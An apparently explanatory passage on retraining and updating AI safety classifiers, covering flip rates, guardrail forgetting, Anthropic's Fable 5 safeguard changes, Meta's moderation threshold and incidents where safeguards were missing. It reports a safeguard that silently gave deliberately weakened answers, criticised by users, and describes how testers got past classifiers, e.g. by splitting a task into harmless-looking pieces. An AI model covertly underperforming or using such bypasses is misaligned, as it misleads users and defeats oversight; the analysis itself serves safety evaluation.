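where $N$ is the number of test items. They compared two copies of a network that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of images. When the team retrained a smaller network, its error rate barely moved, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of the images were negative flips. Their explanation is that training can end at many different solutions that make about the same number of errors on different items.

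Yan and colleagues reduced flips by adding a penalty during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on items that the old model had classified correctly. This cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, though the error rate was slightly higher (30.47%). Replacing both the old and new models with groups of networks that average their answers lowered the flip rate to 1.70%, but the new group had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million.

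Text classifiers behave similarly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues retrained BERT, a small language model, on seven classification tasks, changing only the random seed. On average, 4.31% of test items were negative flips, meaning they went from right to wrong. The rate ranged from 1.95% to 11.43%, though the highest figure is rough because that task had only about 300 test items. When they switched to a larger model for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of items were negative flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports at least 1.55% negative flips from a new seed on tasks where the model outputs a whole structure instead of one label.

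Those models are small and old by current standards, but better models still have the problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five real updates of openly available language models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but every update caused negative flips. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved 121 to 296, depending on the update, and the new models failed 17 to 40 of those.

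Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence predicts which items will flip. If it did so reliably, staff could re-test only the borderline cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on a large multiple-choice exam, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on a small set of programming problems. The exam scores may be more relevant to a safety classifier, because its single decision is more like a multiple-choice answer than a program. Even at 0.84, a team that re-tested only borderline requests would probably miss some flips.

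Going back to the old version causes flips as well. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, and downgrading lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A company that withdraws a bad update therefore regains the old version's strengths but also its weaknesses, which attackers may already know. The flip rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, which matters for classifiers made by giving a language model a written policy to apply.

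An updated classifier can also lose its resistance to some attacks, which ordinary test sets can overlook. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses "robustness negative flips". For example, a new version might catch a plainly worded harmful request as reliably as before but miss a disguised version that its predecessor caught. Staff would discover this only if they tested both versions with disguised requests.

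A team can avoid new misses altogether by running both versions and blocking any request that either one flags. In the invented example, with both thresholds at 0.5, this would leave at most 50 misses a day, all of which the old model already missed. But it would produce between 100,000 and 130,000 false alarms, and every request would need two checks.

### What happens when companies retrain guardrails

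The experiments so far used general models, but recent work has measured updates to guardrails, another name for safety classifiers. The most realistic evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor through six updates between April and June 2026. Each update dealt with a threat that the live version handled badly, such as harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. To limit forgetting, the system trained every version afresh on the data kept from all earlier rounds.

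An update could go live if its F1 score reached 95 out of 100 on the new threat and fell by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The fourth update raised the score for requests to facilitate gambling from 59.97 to 98.61. But the score on a general moderation benchmark from OpenAI fell from 77.75 to 73.76, then recovered to 76.95 with the next version. The rule covered only earlier threats, so it didn't apply to this benchmark. It also compared each version only with the one before it, so small losses could have added up over several rounds. In this case they didn't. The score on the first threat was 96.65 when the guardrail first learned it and 96.24 after the last update.

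Ming and colleagues also report the two error rates separately for two of the threats. The original guardrail raised false alarms on 66.87% of harmless role-play prompts, and retraining cut this to 1.71% without increasing the miss rate. For the gambling threat, the team trained several versions on different selections from the same 4,000 new examples. The best had a miss rate of 1.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Another, which kept different proportions of the easy examples, had rates of 3.4% and 8.0%, so the choice of which easy examples to keep changed the false-alarm rate more than fivefold.

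Retraining can harm a classifier much more when the new data contain nothing about safety. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guardrails further on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards. This result should be treated with caution because the test used only 20 prompts and looked for refusal keywords, whereas guardrails normally output a label. Meta's widely used LlamaGuard scored only 5% on the same test when unmodified, so the test probably doesn't measure how well a guardrail classifies.

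Their results for a third guardrail, WildGuard, are more convincing. On four public collections of harmful prompts, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. A modified training method that protected the model's existing safety behaviour lowered the share to 3.6%, below the original figure. Yet in one category, physical harm, the share rose from 0% to 10%. The percentages suggest that this category had about ten prompts, so the change may reflect a single prompt, but it is still a reason to check each category as well as the total.

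Few companies would update a classifier on general instructions alone, and other methods cause much less forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that learned from successive waves of new jailbreaks and still had an F1 score of 85% to 86% on its original kind of prompt, although a stable F1 score doesn't rule out negative flips. Sangfor's approach of keeping the old training data also seems to have worked. How much a guardrail forgets evidently depends on how staff retrain it.

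### Perspective API: retraining without telling users

Many organisations use a classifier run by another company and have no control over when it changes. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored text for toxicity since 2017. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). News publishers used it to moderate comments, and AI researchers used it to filter training data and to grade language models. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a full list of changes or letting users stay on an older version.

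In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a public collection of about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. With the threshold still at 0.5, the number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 when they were rescored in February 2023. (The paper describes this as a 49% drop, but its own counts give 46%.) About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

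Many of these changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while the score for one containing an obvious obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The new model may well have been better, but people wrongly kept comparing its scores with old ones. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text, using scores from different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. Twenty-four models changed places, and one of OpenAI's moved from 35th to 23rd. A key measure for a recently published method of making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, and the team found no announcement that would explain the drop.

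One recommendation is for benchmarks to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores change, the classifier has changed and the older results need rescoring. Any company that depends on someone else's classifier could run the same inexpensive check every day.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old texts or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, which preserve a record of its behaviour but can't be used to score new text.

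### What vendors tell their users now

In its current moderation guide, OpenAI tells developers that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies based on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time". OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists a dated model, which developers can select to avoid automatic upgrades, and a "latest" version. The guide's code samples use "latest", so developers who copy them will receive each new model automatically. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API* also offers two versions for text moderation and uses the older one by default.

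Staying on a fixed version of a classifier prevents unexpected changes in its behaviour, but that version isn't updated for new attacks and is available only as long as the vendor keeps it running. When the developer does switch, published figures may not help much in choosing a new threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one accuracy figure per category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each figure summarises performance across all thresholds, so a developer can't use it to find the miss rate at a particular one. The document reports that the model was more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages, but doesn't identify any content on which it became worse. Developers have to run both versions on their own traffic to find that out.

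### Can retraining ever be a replacement in kind?

Whether a retrained classifier could qualify for OSHA's exemption depends on what its design specification contains.

If a classifier's specification is its training code, data and settings, retraining with a new random seed meets that specification exactly. Yet in experiments by Xie and colleagues, doing so changed the results on between 2% and 11% of test items from right to wrong. Two pump seals with the same part number also differ slightly, but the manufacturer keeps the differences too small to affect how they work. Nobody has shown that training runs stay within a comparable tolerance.

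A specification based on error rates, such as a miss rate of at most 5% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, is more promising. The new model in the invented example fails this specification at a threshold of 0.5 but passes once the company lowers the threshold. Supporters of an exemption could fairly point out that engineers accept many parts on their rated performance, without asking whether the parts are identical.

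The comparison fails because some people deliberately try to get past a classifier. An error rate is an average over a test set, and attackers' requests are not typical of that set. If the newly missed requests all involve the same trick, anyone who discovers it can use it repeatedly, and the real number of misses could far exceed 50 a day. Separate limits for each type of harm and each known attack would help, but they couldn't cover attacks nobody has thought of yet.

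The exemption is also hard to apply to retrained classifiers in practice. It spares staff a review when they already know that two parts are equivalent, as when a fitter confirms from the part number that a seal is the right one. A company can learn whether a retrained model meets its limits only by testing it, and that testing is most of the work of the review.

The strictest specification would require a classifier to make the same decision on every request. Copying the same weights, threshold and software to another server meets it and is a true replacement in kind. A retrained model would almost never meet it, and companies usually retrain because they want some decisions to change. Decisions can also change while the weights stay the same. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail whose base model stays fixed while the system periodically updates a memory of policies drawn from users' reports.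 These updates change the guardrail's decisions, but a rule that exempts unchanged weights would let them through without review.

Mathematical proof might eventually make an exemption possible. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) seeks formal guarantees that an update won't degrade a model's existing abilities, and notes that the usual methods for reducing forgetting offer none. A retraining that stayed within proven limits would have a stronger case for exemption, but a guarantee about performance on known data would not cover new kinds of attack.

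On present evidence, no retraining should count as a replacement in kind, even a routine one with the same code and data. Management of change allows a short checklist for minor changes, so not every retraining needs a long review or an outside regulator's permission. Speed also matters. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. A review that took several days would cancel that gain and leave the old version's known weakness open in the meantime.

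## How have AI companies changed deployed safety classifiers?

The large AI companies publish less about their updates than Ming and colleagues did about Sangfor's. The most complete public record is for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on that model and its successor, Fable 5.1, at least four times: once after a user backlash, once after the US government intervened, and twice to reduce false alarms.

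### The launch settings

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons, but on Fable 5 it rerouted most requests about biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8.

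Anthropic worried that the model had become good enough to help well-resourced groups do dangerous research. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic knew that the broad classifier would catch many harmless requests, but later explained that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

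Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for rewards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another tester sent harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The launch announcement describes these tests under cybersecurity and gives no comparable results for the biology classifier.

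Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms. Its staff could then compare a new classifier with the old one on real requests.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, specialists write up their findings on a model's abilities, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, makes the final judgement about how those abilities affect the company's overall risk assessment. This procedure covers the model as a whole, and the card doesn't describe a separate approval for changes to a classifier after release.

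### Making a hidden safeguard visible

Anthropic made the first change within days. Originally, when the AI-development classifier fired, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers and developers objected that users could no longer tell whether a poor answer had been sabotaged. By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

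Anthropic's explanation suggests that this change affected the classifier as well as the action. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false alarms.

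A user who sees a notice after every block can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. A classifier that was adequate when attackers got no feedback may therefore be too weak once they get it, even if its weights and threshold stay the same. Widening the classifier to compensate also catches more harmless requests, and Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms as the company refined these classifiers.

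Anthropic recorded the switch in a changelog entry dated 11 June, at the front of the system card. The entry lists the passages staff rewrote but includes no test of the visible version and no estimate to replace the 0.03%. The company was unsure how serious the risk from this kind of request was, so a quick change is easier to defend here than it would have been for biological weapons.

### The export-control order and the retrained cyber classifier

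On 12 June the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The order barred access by anyone outside the United States and by foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial product. Its staff gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. On this account, the researchers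 had got into the safety margin without reaching any capability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is appropriate because a bypass matters mainly for what it adds to the tools attackers already have.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The models were offline, so the hazard was absent and nobody was relying on the old safeguard during the change, as when a chemical plant modifies a relief valve during a shutdown. Few classifier updates happen while the models are offline.

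According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, which would mean about one miss in every thousand attempts, whereas "over 99%" allows up to ten. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports "over 99%", so the lower figure is safer to use.

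Either way, the figure is a miss rate for one technique and doesn't cover variations on it or any other attack. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't mention whether staff checked for negative flips, meaning attacks that the old classifier caught and the new one missed.

The update also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The company acknowledged this but published no rate. Anthropic listed debugging as benign in the categories it published in early July. By the company's own specification, then, the update made the classifier worse at recognizing benign work in order to close a gap that the company considered minor.

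### Was outside testing a condition of the return?

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day.

In between, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Paubox reports that CAISI tested the new classifiers before Anthropic deployed them.

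It isn't publicly known whether passing these tests was a formal condition, and Anthropic doesn't describe it as one. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which implies that the department thought its approval was necessary. In his letter about Mythos 5, he also cited progress in negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments, so the decision seems to have depended on more than the classifier's performance.

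CAISI's verdict is hard to use as evidence about the update. Anthropic reported it without error rates or a description of the tests, and it applied to both versions. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the tests don't show that the new classifier was an improvement, or how much extra protection came with the additional false alarms.

Still, this was prior approval in practice, because an outside body could refuse to let the model return and its experts examined the changed safeguard first. Anthropic has since promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It has also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that the government can test them independently. These promises cover new models and tightened classifiers, but they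 don't clearly cover loosening a classifier on a model that is already public, which Anthropic did next.

### The retrained biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's policy text and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They had then retrained the classifier to match the new text and checked the result.

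In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the update as a loosening, while Anthropic called it an improvement. Both can be right, because the company wrote that it had moved the boundary to let more requests through and that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. In the terms of the previous section, it moved the operating point and replaced the trade-off curve at the same time. Separating the two effects requires the miss rate before and after the update.

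The announcement gives neither. Anthropic reports only that staff verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 85%.

When almost everything a classifier catches is harmless, the drop in fallbacks is weak evidence of how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier rerouted 10,000 biology requests in a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one reroutes 85% fewer. The 1,500 requests it still reroutes could include all 100 dangerous ones or none of them.

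The new policy text makes the comparison even harder because it changes what counts as a miss. To tell whether the classifier improved or the definition became more lenient, staff would have to score both versions of the classifier against both the old and new policy texts. The announcement doesn't specify which text they used.

It also doesn't name an approver. The experts gave feedback, which the company could accept or ignore. Anthropic doesn't mention any testing by CAISI.

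Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, could have included a miss rate for them. The card has a section on how well the cyber classifiers cover harmful requests, but its table of contents lists no equivalent for biology. Another chapter reports tests of the model on conversations about biological weapons, but Anthropic ran them without the classifiers that protect the public product.

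Those tests showed that in long conversations without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), the new model handled the topic of biological weapons worse than Mythos 5 had. Anthropic found that the system prompt on its own website and the other layers of protection helped to close the gap. The missing number is more important because the classifier, one of those layers, now had to make up for a model that was somewhat less reliable by itself.

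### Loosening the cyber classifier

Anthropic also changed its cyber safeguards when it released Fable 5.1. Any user could now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but the classifiers still blocked the same task for compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Anthropic revised its policy so that the classifiers would fire less often on defensive work, such as patching known flaws or responding to an attack.

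Meanwhile, the model being guarded had become more dangerous. With safeguards off, it produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against a version of Firefox's code, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5, one of its less capable models. The update narrowed the list of forbidden tasks but stayed cautious about tasks similar to those still on it.

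Anthropic published more about this update than about the others. Staff estimated misses by running the classifiers on harmful examples covering both prohibited uses and high-risk dual use. The classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they flagged essentially all of the examples. This is good evidence that the loosening didn't create an obvious weakness. But a test can't show further improvement once a classifier scores almost perfectly on it, and this one may be too easy to reveal a weakness that matters only against skilled attackers.

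To measure false alarms, staff sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. A separate comparison on vulnerability finding used traffic that the company's monitoring probes had already flagged. Such a sample can show whether the new classifier blocks less defensive work, but it excludes harmful requests that the probes missed.

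Staff also tested how well the safeguards resist deliberate attack. An automated attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model, sees when it is blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Since the previous release, the team had removed two tasks from this test, added seven and switched to a newer grading model. Scores from the old and new versions would not have been comparable, so the team also ran the revised test on Fable 5 and other earlier models. The NRC's rule against changing equipment and evaluation method together has the same purpose. On the revised test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

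Three outside companies tried to break the safeguards too:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they did get one by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
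- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions.

The four sessions at Trajectory Labs suggest that retraining is unlikely to help when a classifier receives only innocent pieces, because it has nothing to flag. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, in which case the loss of protection is small.

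Anthropic reports fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5 "at launch", before the July retraining increased false alarms. A developer who used the July classifier can't tell from this comparison how much would improve. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session and 85% fewer for medical and biology questions. The biology safeguards hadn't changed, so the 85% figure probably repeats the August result rather than showing a further reduction.

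The September policy may also have undone part of the July tightening. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and three months later Anthropic allowed everyone to do so in source code. The overlap is uncertain because Anthropic's account of the June events doesn't specify whether the researchers worked from source code. The loosening is consistent with Anthropic's view that the reported behaviour was routine defensive work. The tightening had gone through the Department of Commerce, but the system card names no outside approver for the loosening and doesn't list CAISI among the testers of the cyber safeguards.

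Part of the specification can change without an update. With its July list, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. This is a sensible way to judge danger, but as those models improve, a request can go from forbidden to acceptable, and an unchanged classifier may then no longer match its specification. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a famous flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been serious, but the same output today would not be, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

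AI companies face commercial pressure to loosen their classifiers. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Meta raises its threshold

Meta changed its classifiers on a much larger scale in January 2025. They look for posts on Facebook and Instagram that break the company's rules, so the hazard is mostly what users post rather than help from an AI model. The engineering problem is the same, and Meta regularly publishes estimates of how much harmful content remains.

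In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before removing a post, which amounts to raising the threshold. Meta had been removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user report before acting. Automated scanning would focus on serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud.

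The rate of one or two mistakes in ten applies only to the content Meta removed, which was less than 1% of what people posted each day. Mistaken removals therefore made up less than 0.2% of all content, which is still a large number of posts on services with billions of users.

Few companies have described the downside of a higher threshold as plainly as Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the decision a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

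The figures for the first quarter of 2025 fit that prediction. Meta reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States than in the previous quarter. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of such posts in March. The share of views barely changed for most other categories.

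These results suggest that the old threshold had been stricter than necessary for many kinds of content. The evidence has a serious weakness, though, because on the same day Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, including what users may say about immigration and gender. Posts that the new rules permit no longer count as violations, so they can't raise the measured amount of harmful content. Because Meta changed the threshold, the coverage and the policy text together, readers can't tell from its figures what effect each change had.

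The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised Meta in April 2025 for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for publishing nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It recommended that Meta examine whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially those in or near armed conflict, since a global average could hide such a difference. The Board's rules oblige Meta to respond publicly to its recommendations within 60 days, but Meta can decline to follow them. The Board gave its view three months after the changes took effect, too late to stop them.

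### Google and OpenAI

Google made a simpler change in September 2024, when it released updated versions of Gemini 1.5. It announced that the new versions would not by default apply Gemini's adjustable filters for categories such as harassment and dangerous content, so that developers could choose their own settings. A developer who had relied on the old default and switched to the new model without reading the announcement would have lost the filters' protection. Google left the filters in place, so a test of their accuracy would not have revealed the loss.

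OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the upgrade of its moderation model described earlier, for which it published overall accuracy figures but no miss rates.

### What the companies report and what they leave out

| Update | Direction | Evidence on false alarms | Evidence on misses | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, January 2025 | Looser | About half as many mistakes in the US | Small rises in two kinds of harmful content | None |
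| Fable 5, AI-development safeguard, June 2026 | Same subject, visible action | Warning of a possible increase | None | None named |
| Fable 5, cyber classifier, July 2026 | Tighter | More, with no rate | Under 1% for one technique | US Department of Commerce |
| Fable 5, biology classifier, August 2026 | Looser | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No figure | None named |
| Fable 5.1, cyber classifier, September 2026 | Looser | Fewer than at launch | Close to zero on Anthropic's test set | None named |

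In July and August 2026, Anthropic quantified the error that the update was meant to reduce but described the other error only in words. Meta and the September system card did better, providing evidence on both errors. In all five cases, the company did not say in advance what result would make it abandon the update, and did not report the number of negative flips.

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this, because a list of the harmful requests that a new classifier misses would help attackers. But an overall miss rate on a private test set reveals very little to them, and Anthropic published one for cybersecurity in its September card. Companies could do the same for biology, where the possible harm is greater.

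These cases are also the ones that companies chose to announce. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change over time in response to feedback and experience, and it doesn't promise to announce every change. Nobody outside the companies knows how many smaller updates to weights and thresholds they have deployed unannounced.

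## How can an unreviewed change leave a classifier absent or broken?

When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifiers, its staff knew they were changing a safeguard. In three other incidents, people were dealing with what looked like a setting, a database permission or a routine file of detection rules, and a safeguard turned out to be missing or broken. One incident involved Anthropic's biology classifiers. The others happened at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, security companies whose detectors identify bots and intruders rather than dangerous requests to an AI model. The main harm in those two cases was lost service, not missed attacks.

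### Anthropic: eleven months without biology classifiers

Contractors from outside companies converse with Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with biology classifiers, until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms these contractors use. Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026.

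About 50,000 people had this access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which quotes the report at length. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic had left the vetting to the vendors, and many vendors' checks were too weak to keep out even someone trying to make a known type of weapon.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Some exemptions were deliberate. Anthropic wrote in a 2025 summary of its safeguards that it let some users access models without these classifiers. The mistake was exempting too many people.

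The classifiers had never run on this traffic, so the gap came from the change that introduced them, not from removing a working barrier. A chemical plant would have carried out a pre-startup safety review at that point. A single harmful test request from a contractor's account would have gone through unblocked and exposed the problem.

The hazard also grew while the classifier was missing. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, with no biology classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic contained this second problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

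### How much risk did the gap create?

Anthropic looked for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

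This review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that a would-be attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would have looked like part of the job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts (8%). Even if 30 of the 378 had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 8% of the time. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some harmful conversations.

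Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. The ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the main reason: serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most of the affected conversations were short. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi disputes the general assumption that help takes this long, because someone stuck on one or two specific problems might need only a single good answer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that any of the affected conversations were dangerous.

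Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk as very low without considering the human feedback platforms. The company has since raised its rating for that time to low, and it believes the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely. The same report describes one in a different kind of safeguard. As thezvi quotes it, filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misaligned behaviour out of training data were misconfigured, and for several generations of models nobody noticed that they weren't removing the transcripts.

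### Cloudflare: a database change breaks a bot detector

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product includes a machine-learning model that scores each request to help tell automated traffic from people, and customers can block traffic based on the score. The model depends on a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses to make predictions. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly.

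Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see details of underlying tables that they could already access indirectly. It was meant to allow limits to be applied to individual users, so that one user's bad query wouldn't affect everyone else.

However, the query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database to look in. It had always received one set of columns. After the change it also received duplicates from the underlying tables, and these went into the file as extra features. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features.)

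Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its traffic-handling software, and the two versions failed differently. The newer version did not handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots then blocked large numbers of real visitors.

The second failure is more instructive for safety classifiers because the detector still appeared to be working. On this scale, a score of zero made a visitor look like a bot, so the fault caused false alarms and people complained. If a similar fault set all of a safety classifier's scores to zero, the classifier would let everything through, and users would notice only that it no longer blocked anything.

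The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database the query ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down. By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file was the cause. It stopped distributing new files at 14:24, deployed an earlier version at 14:30, and had everything working by 17:06.

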